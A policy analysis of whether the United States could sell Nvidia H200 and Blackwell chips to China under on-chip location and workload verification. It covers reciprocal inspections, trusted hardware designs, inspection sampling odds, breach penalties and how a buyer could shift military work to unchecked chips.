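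In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips for inference where they could. Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while continuing to pursue self-sufficiency.

ByteDance and Tencent received the summer's first deliveries. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) then reported that other companies could follow. By November, several major internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

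Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, which the Financial Times put at up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, but Hong Kong did not have enough data center capacity. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculates the power needed at about 10 kW for each eight-chip server:

100,000 chips ÷ 8 × 10 kW = 125 MW

Hong Kong's 47 data centers had a combined capacity of about 581 MW. One company's full allowance would use more than a fifth of that, and Nvidia's stock of 500,000 chips would need more than the total. A planned group of data centers would not open until 2029. Permission to use the chips in Hong Kong was therefore worth little to most buyers, and the mainland market stayed largely open for Chinese chipmakers.

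In the summer, a year after demanding proof that the H20 was safe, Beijing let two of China's largest internet companies install a stronger Nvidia chip on the mainland. It had either received enough reassurance or decided that the need for training capacity outweighed the security risk. The same tradeoff could lead it to accept some monitoring in return for Blackwells, at least at a few private companies.

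### How much monitoring have Chinese companies accepted?

Many Chinese companies have accepted monitoring and the possibility of a shutdown when renting American chips in foreign data centers. The cloud provider measures how much computing each customer uses, and Tang and Tran note that it can in principle reduce or cut off access immediately. But these were commercial providers outside China, and Chinese companies might be more reluctant if the records went to the US government.

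Chinese buyers have also accepted some written disclosure to Washington, such as the list of remote users that the H200 rule requires. Nvidia's lawyer had called identifying cloud customers in advance a deal-killer, but Nvidia had its own reasons to resist paperwork, so his warning is only rough evidence of what its customers would tolerate.

Neither renting chips abroad nor disclosing a list of customers shows how Beijing would react to on-chip verification. Renting abroad puts no American monitoring equipment on Chinese soil, and the list is a one-time disclosure that the company can prepare and edit. On-chip verification would create a permanent channel from a Chinese data center to an outside party.

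Nvidia's requirement that overseas neoclouds use its Fleet Intelligence tool could provide better evidence of how Chinese customers react to verification. If they keep renting from these neoclouds within the limits of US law, they probably do not mind the location checks much. If they move to unmonitored data centers or Huawei chips at similar prices, even basic checks may put them off. Nvidia defended monitoring software as optional in 2025, so Chinese officials may also see the requirement as proof that optional monitoring becomes mandatory.

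### Three possible offers

In this hypothetical, the Chinese cloud company can choose among ordinary H200s, Blackwells with location checks, and Blackwells that also report on their workloads. The likely responses in the table are judgments, because neither Washington nor Nvidia is known to have offered China either kind of verified Blackwell.

| Offer | What outsiders learn after delivery | Closest evidence | Company's likely response | Beijing's likely response |
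|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s without on-chip checks | Whatever the buyer reports | The imports of 2026 | Accept | Allow limited numbers, mainly for training |
| Blackwells with location checks | Chip identity and approximate location | The H20 dispute and rentals abroad | Probably accept | Might allow a small number if nobody can shut them off remotely |
| Blackwells with workload checks | Some information about customers or training runs | Rentals abroad, but with a commercial provider | Depends on how much the checks reveal | Probably refuse unless China can inspect the system and limit its reports |

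The second offer is probably the best for the company. If the October price quotes are accurate, buyers on the unofficial market were willing to consider paying at least 14 million yuan (about $2.1 million) more for a Blackwell server than for an H200 server. That premium would fall if Nvidia could sell Blackwells legally, but it is large enough to suggest that many companies would put up with some inconvenience, especially since a legal purchase would also include Nvidia's support.

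Location checks would reveal little that Washington did not already know, but they would limit Beijing's ability to move the chips to another user in an emergency. The chips would also have to contact an outside server regularly, and Beijing would have to trust their firmware. An offer could reduce these concerns by letting Chinese engineers inspect the firmware, limiting each chip's reply to a random number and a signature, and ruling out any shutdown mechanism.

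China would find workload checks much harder to accept. To work out what someone is doing on a cloud service, an outsider may need to compare activity across many accounts and look at payment records or patterns of access. This information could expose a customer's business plans as well as a forbidden military project. A narrower check might report only whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size. That would reveal less, but it would still disclose something about China's training work. Beijing wants H200s mainly for training and prefers Chinese chips for inference, and their use in training is also why the sale worries Washington.

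Hong Kong could be a practical place for a first trial. Beijing already prefers to keep many Nvidia chips there, and a small project would avoid the city's power shortage. At the server power use given above, 4,000 H200s need about 5 MW, and the trial would use only 10 MW even if Blackwells needed twice as much. A successful trial in Hong Kong would not show whether Beijing would allow the same monitoring in Inner Mongolia.

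### What would predict Beijing's answer?

Beijing should accept a verified chip if:

value of the extra compute > cost of what the checks reveal + expected cost of a cutoff + harm to domestic chipmakers

The value of the extra compute is the easiest part to estimate, because price quotes, waiting lists for Huawei chips and failed attempts to train on them provide some evidence. If an H200 server's price fell back to its 2025 level because Huawei had increased production, Beijing would have less reason to bargain. If the price kept rising while Beijing held back imports, that would suggest Beijing highly values protecting its own industry.

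Harm to domestic chipmakers would be easier to judge if Beijing published its import criteria. It could approve verified Blackwells only for companies that also bought a set share of their chips from Chinese makers, as it has reportedly considered for other foreign chips. That would suggest officials saw the offer mainly as a question of industrial policy. If Beijing banned the chips from government networks but approved them elsewhere, that would suggest officials were more concerned about security.

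No public evidence shows how much China would object to what the checks would reveal. The H20 dispute involved an alleged hidden feature, while a verification deal would involve a disclosed one that both sides had agreed on. Beijing might find the disclosed feature less alarming because its engineers could examine it, or more humiliating because it would have to consent to it. It would help if the Cyberspace Administration of China first said what proof would satisfy it that a chip could report its location without exposing data or allowing a remote shutdown. If no proof would be enough, the offer of a better chip is unlikely to persuade it.

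## Should the seller's own chips be verified too?

The United States could reasonably ask for location checks on the chips it sells without letting China check any American chips, which is called one-sided verification. If it also wants reports on what the chips are doing, it will probably have to accept some checks on its own AI industry. Under reciprocal verification, each country would check comparable chips in the other.

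### The case for checking only the buyer

In the basic bargain, China provides the evidence in return for the 100,000 H200s. Beijing can decide whether the H200s are worth having without knowing where Google keeps its chips.

A one-sided deal is also easier to set up, because Washington could write the checks into an export license and a sales contract. It would need Beijing's consent but not a treaty. Aarne and Petrie's FlexHEG report on international security says verification hardware could enforce one country's export controls even if other countries did not trust it, although trust would help sales.

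Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify a deal to supply AI chips today, as long as the supplier can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse. They think states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. A one-sided deal with workload checks would face the same technical problem, though in one data center instead of across the American AI industry.

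### The case for checking both sides

If verification were reciprocal, China would learn something about how American laboratories use their compute. Each country has reason to fear that the other would ignore a limit it had accepted. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Chinese officials could have the same doubt about the United States. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could start checking each other informally, before any treaty, since a government that can see its rivals following a safety rule has less reason to break that rule itself.

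Verifying the seller's chips too would make it harder for Chinese regulators to call the monitoring device an American spying tool, because the same device, with the same firmware, would be running in American data centers and reporting to Chinese inspectors.

If American and Chinese chips used the same verification design, both sides would have more reason to keep it secure, because a backdoor could expose American data as well as Chinese data. That incentive is weaker if the manufacturer can send flawed devices only to China. Aarne and Petrie propose preventing this by assigning finished devices to customers at random.

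The most ambitious proposal would rely on human inspectors instead of new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees and would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article argues that both governments would want this because rogue AI systems or AI-assisted terrorism would endanger both countries wherever the technology came from.

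That argument is about an agreement to slow down AI development, which would involve much more than a chip sale. If the United States both supplied the chips and opened its laboratories, it would have good reason to ask for more than evidence about 100,000 H200s, such as checks on Huawei's chips.

### Partial reciprocity

The United States could put 100,000 of its own chips under the same checks. American companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, so the checks would cover about 0.7% of them, and Washington could choose a data center that does nothing important. This would show that Americans were willing to accept the device themselves, but China would learn little about American AI.

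Matching the share of chips would expose far more American chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. The order equals about 9% of China's chips, and the same share of the American stock is about 1.25 million chips.

A third possibility is to check only the largest American training sites. Most of their locations are not secret. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centers around the world that house about 3 million frontier chips. China could learn about the largest training runs from checks at the American sites, unless a laboratory spread its training over smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might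 train a large model together. Satellites may miss sites that small.

If secure chips were scarce, a laboratory could use a few just to run safety tests on a finished model. Aarne and Petrie think this would provide much of the reassurance with far fewer devices. China would learn how the model performed on the tests but not how the laboratory had trained it.

Washington could also promise to accept the same verification once the technology has been tested, and some tests have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its pilot system on a rack of H200s, which records network traffic and re-runs some of the work. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods on H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies develop this technology, so the team's independence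 matters.

China would have little reason to trust a promise that American chips would be verified later. A better arrangement would begin location checks on the Chinese chips immediately, but require workload reports from them only once an American site was sending the same reports. If Washington delayed, it would not receive the workload reports, which are the information it wants most.

Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for volunteering some of a country's own sites for inspection. In 1967, countries such as West Germany complained that inspections under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would disadvantage their nuclear industries. President Johnson offered to let international inspectors into American nuclear facilities too, except those with direct national security significance.

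### A device both countries could trust

A signed report is useful only if the country receiving it believes that the other side could not have rigged the device. That trust would have to cover both FlexHEG's processor and its enclosure. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They set out four ways to reassure both sides.

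**Reviewing an existing design** would be the quickest option. Experts from both countries would examine a security processor that companies already use and ask the reason for every design choice. But commercial designers usually work in a hurry and plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. Open-source designs reduce that problem, though reviewers could still miss a subtle weakness.

**Designing a new device together** would make a weakness harder to hide, because each country's engineers could challenge the other's choices before anyone built it. Aarne and Petrie think this may be especially necessary for the enclosure. Mathematical methods can help verify software and processor logic afterward, but they are much less useful for physical defenses.

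The device could have two processors, one from each country, and lock if they disagree. Each country could then rely on its own processor, and a backdoor in either one would be of little use. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection that both countries trust, perhaps two nested enclosures, one built by each side. In Aarne and Petrie's example, security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. At $30,000 per chip, that increase would add $150 million to the order.

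The United States could build the enclosures for Chinese-owned chips, and China could build those for American-owned chips. Each country would want to build enclosures that the other could not open. An American engineer who knew a secret way into an enclosure would still have to reach a chip inside a Chinese data center, and guards could prevent that.

Aarne and Petrie think this last approach would fail for the processor itself, because the licensing mechanism could contain deliberate flaws. Guards would not help, since the processor's maker might be able to exploit such a flaw without physical access to the chip. China would have the same worry about a one-sided sale of chips with an American-designed guarantee processor.

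Aarne and Petrie expect that a practical device would combine approaches, such as an existing processor design inside a jointly designed enclosure.

Even if a chip's design is trusted, the factory may not have built it faithfully. A manufacturer could make tiny changes to the silicon or swap a component during packaging, and no software update would fix either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique good enough against a highly capable attacker.

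Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of both sides in the factories and examining a random sample of the finished devices, such as one in every thousand. If 1,000 of the 100,000 devices were compromised, that sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A sample of 300 would raise the chance to 95% and cost only $9 million, even if the examination destroyed every chip in the sample.

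Cankaya and colleagues propose avoiding the shared processor altogether by checking the data center's connections to the outside world:

1. A gateway device copies all data entering or leaving and computes a hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the record.
2. The inspecting country receives only the hashes. The operator watches the same outgoing signal through an optical splitter to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
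3. The operator keeps the original records. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching records in a secure facility.
4. The facility re-runs the work and checks that it matches, without showing the contents to the inspectors.

If the operator had misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random challenges would catch at least one about 96% of the time. The design is meant for existing data centers with around 100,000 chips, so the seller would not have to wait for new chips. But inspectors would need to make sure there was no hidden cable or radio link. The gateway is designed to make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building, but it would not stop the computation itself.

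### What would inspections cost the United States?

The most obvious risk is that inspectors would learn company secrets. An American laboratory's code and model weights may be worth far more than the $3 billion order. AI Frontiers argues that spies and departing employees already carry many secrets between companies and countries. That may be true, but an inspector with access to the code could read all of it, whereas theft takes effort and can fail.

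Technical methods such as zero-knowledge proofs could limit what inspectors see. The laboratory would prove mathematically that a computation followed an agreed rule without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that these proofs do not require trusting a hardware maker, but identifies the computing power they need as the main obstacle.

Re-running selected work in a neutral data center should be cheaper. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows the relevant settings can reproduce a model's answers exactly, so a cheater could not blame a mismatch on small differences between runs. The two countries would still need a data center they both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange.

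Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H200, already have secure enclaves, which hide data from the computer's owner while a program runs. Harack and colleagues warn that Nvidia did not design the enclaves to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari cites an assessment that enclaves cannot yet verify workloads in detail unless someone sees the customer's code or data.

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to lock a newly trained model with one key from each country until it has passed its checks. The lock would prevent the laboratory from using the model early and the inspectors from reading it. Harack and colleagues think the delay would usefully push the laboratory to cooperate. An American company racing a Chinese competitor would probably object that China could delay the company's product by withholding a key.

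An outside power meter would reveal much less, but it could not confirm by itself that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle states, all of which affect power use.

Military sites would be even harder to open to inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data center could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that it had followed an agreed rule. The data center's existence and some of its activities might still be secret. Washington would probably exclude such sites, as Johnson did, and China would have to decide how much it could learn from the other sites.

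**Legal authority** is another difficulty, because private companies own most American AI chips. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the government could make those companies admit Chinese inspectors. It passed a similar law for chemical weapons inspections in 1998, which lets international inspectors into private plants and provides for a warrant if the owner refuses.

The United States does not yet require even disclosures that are much less intrusive than chip verification. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million. They think the Chinese government faces fewer political obstacles, although several agencies there share responsibility for overseeing AI. A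 small trial with an American company that volunteered could avoid much of the legal problem.

**The number of chips** matters less than the fraction inspectors suspect someone has altered, which mostly determines how many they need to examine. The American stock is 140 times the size of the order, so to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips, they would have to examine 42,000 American chips, compared with 300 H200s from the order. If they were looking for 100,000 altered American chips, a sample of about 420 would be enough.

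Equipping the chips would take longer than sampling them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find those devices easier to disconnect.

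### What have governments and laboratories said?

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither has publicly offered to let the other check its compute, and the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain nothing about verification.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity" but, as reported, did not apply this to chip inspections.

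Nine days later, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He and President Xi did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Chinese state media reports that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither article mentions inspections.

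American laboratories have been more open to the idea. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a call by more than a thousand AI company employees for the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The endorsement does not commit either company to admitting Chinese inspectors. Anthropic already lets a US government institute test its models before release, but Clark (2025), one of its founders, stressed in testimony to Congress that the company keeps "full autonomy" over whether to release them.

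McGuire, the former National Security Council official who criticized the H200 rule, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as current US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. IFP, the think tank where Burga works, proposes using the new dialogue to prepare verification measures. Engineers from both countries could begin by reviewing an open-source security processor together, without either government having to open a data center to inspection.

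## Would verified chips be safe to sell to a rival?

Verified H200s would be safer to sell to China than the unverified H200s that Washington has already licensed. Selling verified Blackwells in large numbers would be riskier than selling none. Nobody has shown that the checks could withstand attack by a state that possesses the chips, and even if the checks worked, the chips would strengthen China's AI industry.

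### Four ways a sale could do harm

By a strict standard, selling verified chips is safe if it leaves the United States no worse off than refusing to sell. By a looser standard, the sale only has to be no worse than what would probably happen otherwise, such as an unverified sale or smuggling. People who disagree about verified chips are often using different standards.

By either standard, selling 100,000 H200s to the Chinese cloud company could do harm in four ways:

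- Diversion: someone moves the chips to a user the license forbids.
- Forbidden use: the company keeps the chips but trains a military model on them, or rents them to someone who does.
- Defeated checks: someone tampers with the verification so that forbidden activity looks lawful.
- A stronger rival: the company obeys every rule, and China's AI industry gains on America's anyway.

Location checks address diversion. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that the checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

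Forbidden use is harder to detect. Customer checks help before the sale. Audits or workload reports could help afterward, but the 2026 rule requires neither, and IAPS doubts that BIS would even notice if a Chinese company gave a forbidden user remote access. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence could also provide evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them among six largely independent layers of verification. A Chinese engineer who reported military work to Americans would be taking an enormous risk, so the seller would depend mostly on intelligence, which needs no Chinese consent.

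Protective enclosures, seals and inspections make it difficult to tamper with a chip's checks or help reveal tampering, but they don't show what an untampered chip is computing.

No form of verification can stop the chips from making a rival stronger, because verification shows whether the buyer is following the rules, and the rival would gain strength from work the rules allow. Limiting how many chips can work together would reduce this harm somewhat, but only by making the chips less useful, much as selling a weaker chip would.

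### How much stronger?

McGuire estimates that one million H200s would increase the compute China installs in 2026 by 250% over what Chinese chips alone would provide, so the order for 100,000 would increase it by 25%. IAPS cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper chips a year, so the order equals two to five months of Chinese production.

Chinese developers would probably make good use of the extra chips. They used American hardware to train 100 of 103 Chinese AI models released in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). The article adds that buyers of American chips don't have to use American models. A Chinese company can use its H200s to train a competitor to ChatGPT and offer it worldwide.

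Refusing to sell can strengthen a rival too. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, supports keeping advanced chips out of China's military systems, but argues that restrictions as broad as the one on the H20 push American firms out of the market and create openings for Chinese chipmakers. This is a serious concern over a decade or so, but less of one in 2026, when Huawei could not meet existing demand.

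### The case for refusing

Burga would not sell verified chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the security features. In the Q&A accompanying his proposal on rebuilding.tech, he adds that faking the locations of thousands of chips might be feasible only for a hostile state with physical access to them. Location checks are therefore promising in Malaysia but much less so in China.

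His plan for friendlier countries also has a safety margin that a sale to China would lack. If the features failed in those countries, US controls would be no weaker. But if Washington lifted a ban to sell verified chips to China and the features failed, China would have chips it could not have bought under the ban.

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would go further and deny China all AI chips. He argues that no policy can be permissive, practical and enforceable and also protect national security. In his view, the sales bring modest gains to a handful of chip companies but help China's military and create stronger competitors for every other American technology company.

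McGuire was criticizing a rule that depends on written promises. Reliable on-chip evidence would weaken his objection that nobody can enforce the conditions, but not his objection to the amount of compute. Better verification would therefore matter little to anyone who accepts the second objection.

### What would happen otherwise?

The best reply to Burga and McGuire is that refusing to sell does not keep American chips out of China. By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers, with no known on-chip checks. CSET calls it "indisputable" that people are also diverting chips to China and other unauthorized countries, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS has too few resources to stop this smuggling. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers use chips, governments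 could meet their security goals without banning sales to whole countries.

Checks can also deter cheating without catching every cheater. If someone who is caught gains nothing from the attempt, cheating is a bad bet when:

chance of detection > gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if caught)

AI Frontiers describes a case in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million, or roughly $37,000 each, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If a smuggler makes $10,000 on each chip that gets through and loses $37,000 on each one that doesn't, a 21% chance of detection is enough to make the business unprofitable. The $10,000 is an assumption, but the required chance stays below 50% as long as the profit is less than the chip's value.

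This reply is convincing for the H200. Washington has already decided to sell it, so location checks would give the United States evidence it lacks.

The reply is weaker for Blackwell because an unverified sale was not the likely alternative in December 2026. Congress was preparing to ban such sales for at least 18 months, and President Trump had repeatedly supported keeping Blackwells from China, according to Eastland. Even Nvidia had signaled it was open to supporting limits on sales to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Smuggling was still a realistic alternative, but Washington can fight it with location checks in Malaysia and elsewhere without selling Blackwells to China.

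That could change when a ban expires. McGuire calculates that if Washington applied its H200 formula to a later Blackwell chip, the GB300, Nvidia could sell China 2.5 million of them, which would increase the compute China installs in a year by more than 1,000%. If those sales would go ahead with or without checks, the checks would be worth having.

### How a state differs from a smuggler

Checks deter smugglers if they make smuggling unprofitable, but a government might accept a loss on chips to get a military model it could not otherwise train. It also has specialized laboratories and doesn't need to fear arrest. The Chinese government could order a company to cooperate and could decide when inspectors may enter the country. It could follow the rules for years, then break them in a crisis, when the seller's threats would matter least.

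Ansari sets different security standards for different attackers. Existing techniques, properly applied, could in principle stop most attempts by ordinary companies to evade the rules. A state could probably break the protections on an individual chip, but Ansari thinks doing this one by one for thousands of chips is economically implausible. He worries more about someone compromising a whole production run before the chips leave the factory. China would find that harder to do with chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

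His reassurance about scale depends on each chip requiring separate work. If a state found a weakness that all the chips shared, altering each additional chip could take very little time or money. Burga's proposed security certificate reflects this concern, giving as an example of adequate protection a feature that takes significant time or money to remove from every additional chip.

The best existing enclosures protect small processors that handle secret keys, for example in banking. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne found four devices on the market with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken them, but they could not tell how well the devices would resist an attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt the enclosures to AI chips, which give off far more heat.

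The standard may be too low for this purpose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that includes protecting AI models from theft, notes that the latest version of FIPS 140 was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind, and calls for stricter specifications. One new design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), is meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, but it is for future chips.

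Baker and colleagues think that, until researchers make substantial progress, a state will probably be able to get around both the verification features built into chips and the devices attached to them. They expect that states could eventually become confident in several kinds of technical verification. Their report is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, but Petrie and Aarne, who are developing this technology, are similarly cautious. They think software checks based on current chips' security features would probably fail against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access.

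### The odds of finding altered chips

Inspections make up for some of this weakness, because altering many chips in a working data center without leaving evidence would be difficult. The sampling arithmetic that Aarne and Petrie use for newly made devices also works here. If inspectors examine one in every 1,000 of the cloud company's H200s, and the company has altered 1,000 of them, the chance of examining at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. The exponent is the number of altered chips, so the chance falls quickly when there are fewer of them:

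| Altered chips | Chance in one inspection | Chance in 12 monthly inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% |

The last column assumes that the inspectors draw a new random sample each month and that the altered chips stay in the data center. The inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips in a single visit to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips.

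A small number of altered chips would take a long time to train a large model. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H200s would need about 290 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 100 would need almost eight years. The few altered chips that inspectors would probably miss are therefore more useful for running a finished model or adapting it to military work.

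These odds assume that the inspectors have a complete register of the chips, choose the sample themselves and recognize any altered chip they see. They also assume that the company doesn't have time to remove altered chips before the inspectors arrive. If the inspectors recognized only half of the altered chips they saw, the 63% chance would fall to 39%, and the 9.5% chance to about 5%.

The last assumption could easily fail. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill, as passed by a House committee in March 2026, allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound. If China also insisted on choosing the dates, as it did for visits to check American computers, the percentages in the table would mean very little.

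### What happens after a breach?

Suppose 300 of the 100,000 chips stop responding to location checks. They might be broken, offline for maintenance or on their way to a military laboratory. The seller would first have to ask for an explanation and send inspectors.

A refusal to admit inspectors should count as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make it a violation in its own right. Without such a rule, a company that had altered its chips could keep inspectors out and claim that nobody had proved a violation.

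Verification also requires someone with an incentive to find breaches, and Nvidia would lose sales if it reported a good customer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the location system, and that a single organization be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands.

Once the seller has confirmed a serious breach, it could cancel the remaining deliveries, refuse to sell the company newer chips and impose sanctions. If the chips needed operating licenses, it could also stop renewing those licenses. Ordinary H200s have no off switch, and IAPS says that BIS has "almost zero leverage" after delivery.

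If Nvidia delivers the order in ten batches of 10,000, the threat to stop deliveries weakens with each one. Suppose that each chip is worth $10,000 more to the company than it costs, and that a secret training run is worth $300 million to whoever ordered it. The figures are invented, but they show how the company's incentives change:

| Batches delivered | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter |
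|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 million | 25% |
| 5 | $500 million | 38% |
| 8 | $200 million | 60% |
| 9 | $100 million | 75% |

If the run used 1,000 altered chips, an inspection with a 63% chance of finding one would deter the run through the arrival of the eighth batch, but not after the ninth. The seller would then need more frequent inspections or another penalty, such as withholding the next generation of chips. If the Chinese government valued the run at $3 billion, the required chance would be 77% even in the first row.

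Washington also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Congress was inclined to punish China in late 2026, but a president might prefer to overlook a breach during trade talks. A law that automatically suspended deliveries after a confirmed breach would make the threat more credible, because the president would have to act to restore them.

### Which chips, with which checks?

Whether a sale would be safe depends on the chip as well as the verification. These judgments are about sales to China as of December 2026. Where the two standards of safety lead to different conclusions, the judgments cover both.

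| Chip | No on-chip checks | Location checks and random inspections | Workload checks that have survived hostile testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than China can make in volume | Fairly safe in limited numbers | A little safer | Probably not worth the trouble |
| H200 | Depends on the buyer's promises | Safer than the 2026 policy, but still riskier than refusing | Reasonable in limited numbers |
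| Blackwell or later | Unsafe | Too risky beyond a small trial | Possible in limited numbers; a large sale would still strengthen a rival |

No workload check belongs in the last column yet. For the H200, the seller can have location checks now and could add audits of the cloud company's records. These measures would make a sale easier to defend to someone who thinks Washington will sell H200s anyway. They would not persuade McGuire. By the strict standard he would be right, because the chips would add to China's compute and the cloud company could move its military work to chips nobody checks.

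A trial with 4,000 Blackwells would limit the damage if every check failed. Even if each chip counted as three H100-equivalents, the trial would add less than half a percent to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute, while a sale of 100,000 would add more than 10%. The seller could therefore risk a failed trial to learn from it, but it should not make the larger sale until independent teams with physical access to the chips had tried to defeat the checks and the public results showed that large-scale tampering was likely to be caught.

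## What if sensitive work moves to chips nobody checks?

A buyer can keep every promise in a verified sale and still gain compute for its military by running civilian work on the verified chips and sensitive work on chips that nobody outside the country checks. This is called segregation. China could do it easily because its unchecked chips probably total about two million H100-equivalents, some 20 times the order for 100,000 H200s.

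### The arithmetic of segregation

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute that nobody checks. Civilians use 80 and the military uses 20. The country then buys 80 verified units, moves all its civilian work to them, and gives all 100 unchecked units to the military.

| | Civilian work on unchecked chips | Military work on unchecked chips | Civilian work on verified chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 80 | 20 | 0 |
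| After the sale | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Later, if civilian work doubles to 160 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

After the sale, the military has five times as much compute, yet no verified chip has been used for anything forbidden. The chips are at the declared address and run approved firmware, and their workload reports accurately describe chatbots and shopping assistants. The buyer hasn't broken any rules, because an export license restricts only the chips it covers, not the country's other computers.

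In general:

compute left for the military = unchecked chips + verified chips − civilian work

The military cannot use the verified chips, so it can have at most the country's unchecked ones. Suppose the country has 100 unchecked chips and enough civilian work to fill 80. If it bought 80 more, the military could use 100 chips whether or not the new ones were verified. If it bought 120, the military could use 100 if the new chips were verified and 140 if they were not. On-chip checks therefore limit the military only when the country has more verified chips than civilian work to run on them.

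China is far from that point. Its companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, so they could fill any plausible number of verified chips with civilian work. By this arithmetic, a verified chip could add about as much to China's military compute as an ordinary one. Verification would still keep the better chip, the H200, from the military, which would instead get the Huawei chip that the cloud company no longer needed.

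The arithmetic shows what a government could do, but its actual choice may differ. A government that badly wanted 100 military units could have taken them from civilian users before the sale. The sale makes that choice easier because civilian users no longer lose anything.

China could also move sensitive work to unchecked chips even if it had no plan to exploit the deal. In 2025 Beijing discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. It would have even more reason to keep such work off a chip that reports to outsiders.

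### When segregation does not help the military

Moving sensitive work to unchecked chips helps a rival only if those chips suit the work. Huawei's chips have proved harder to train on than Nvidia's, so the chips the cloud company freed would probably be better for running a finished military model than for training a new one.

Some tasks also need a single large cluster. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would occupy about 320,000 linked H100-equivalents for 90 days. Two million H100-equivalents spread over many owners, buildings and chip designs could not easily provide such a cluster. The verified chips might then form the only suitable cluster in the country, which would make checks on them very important, at least until distributed training improves.

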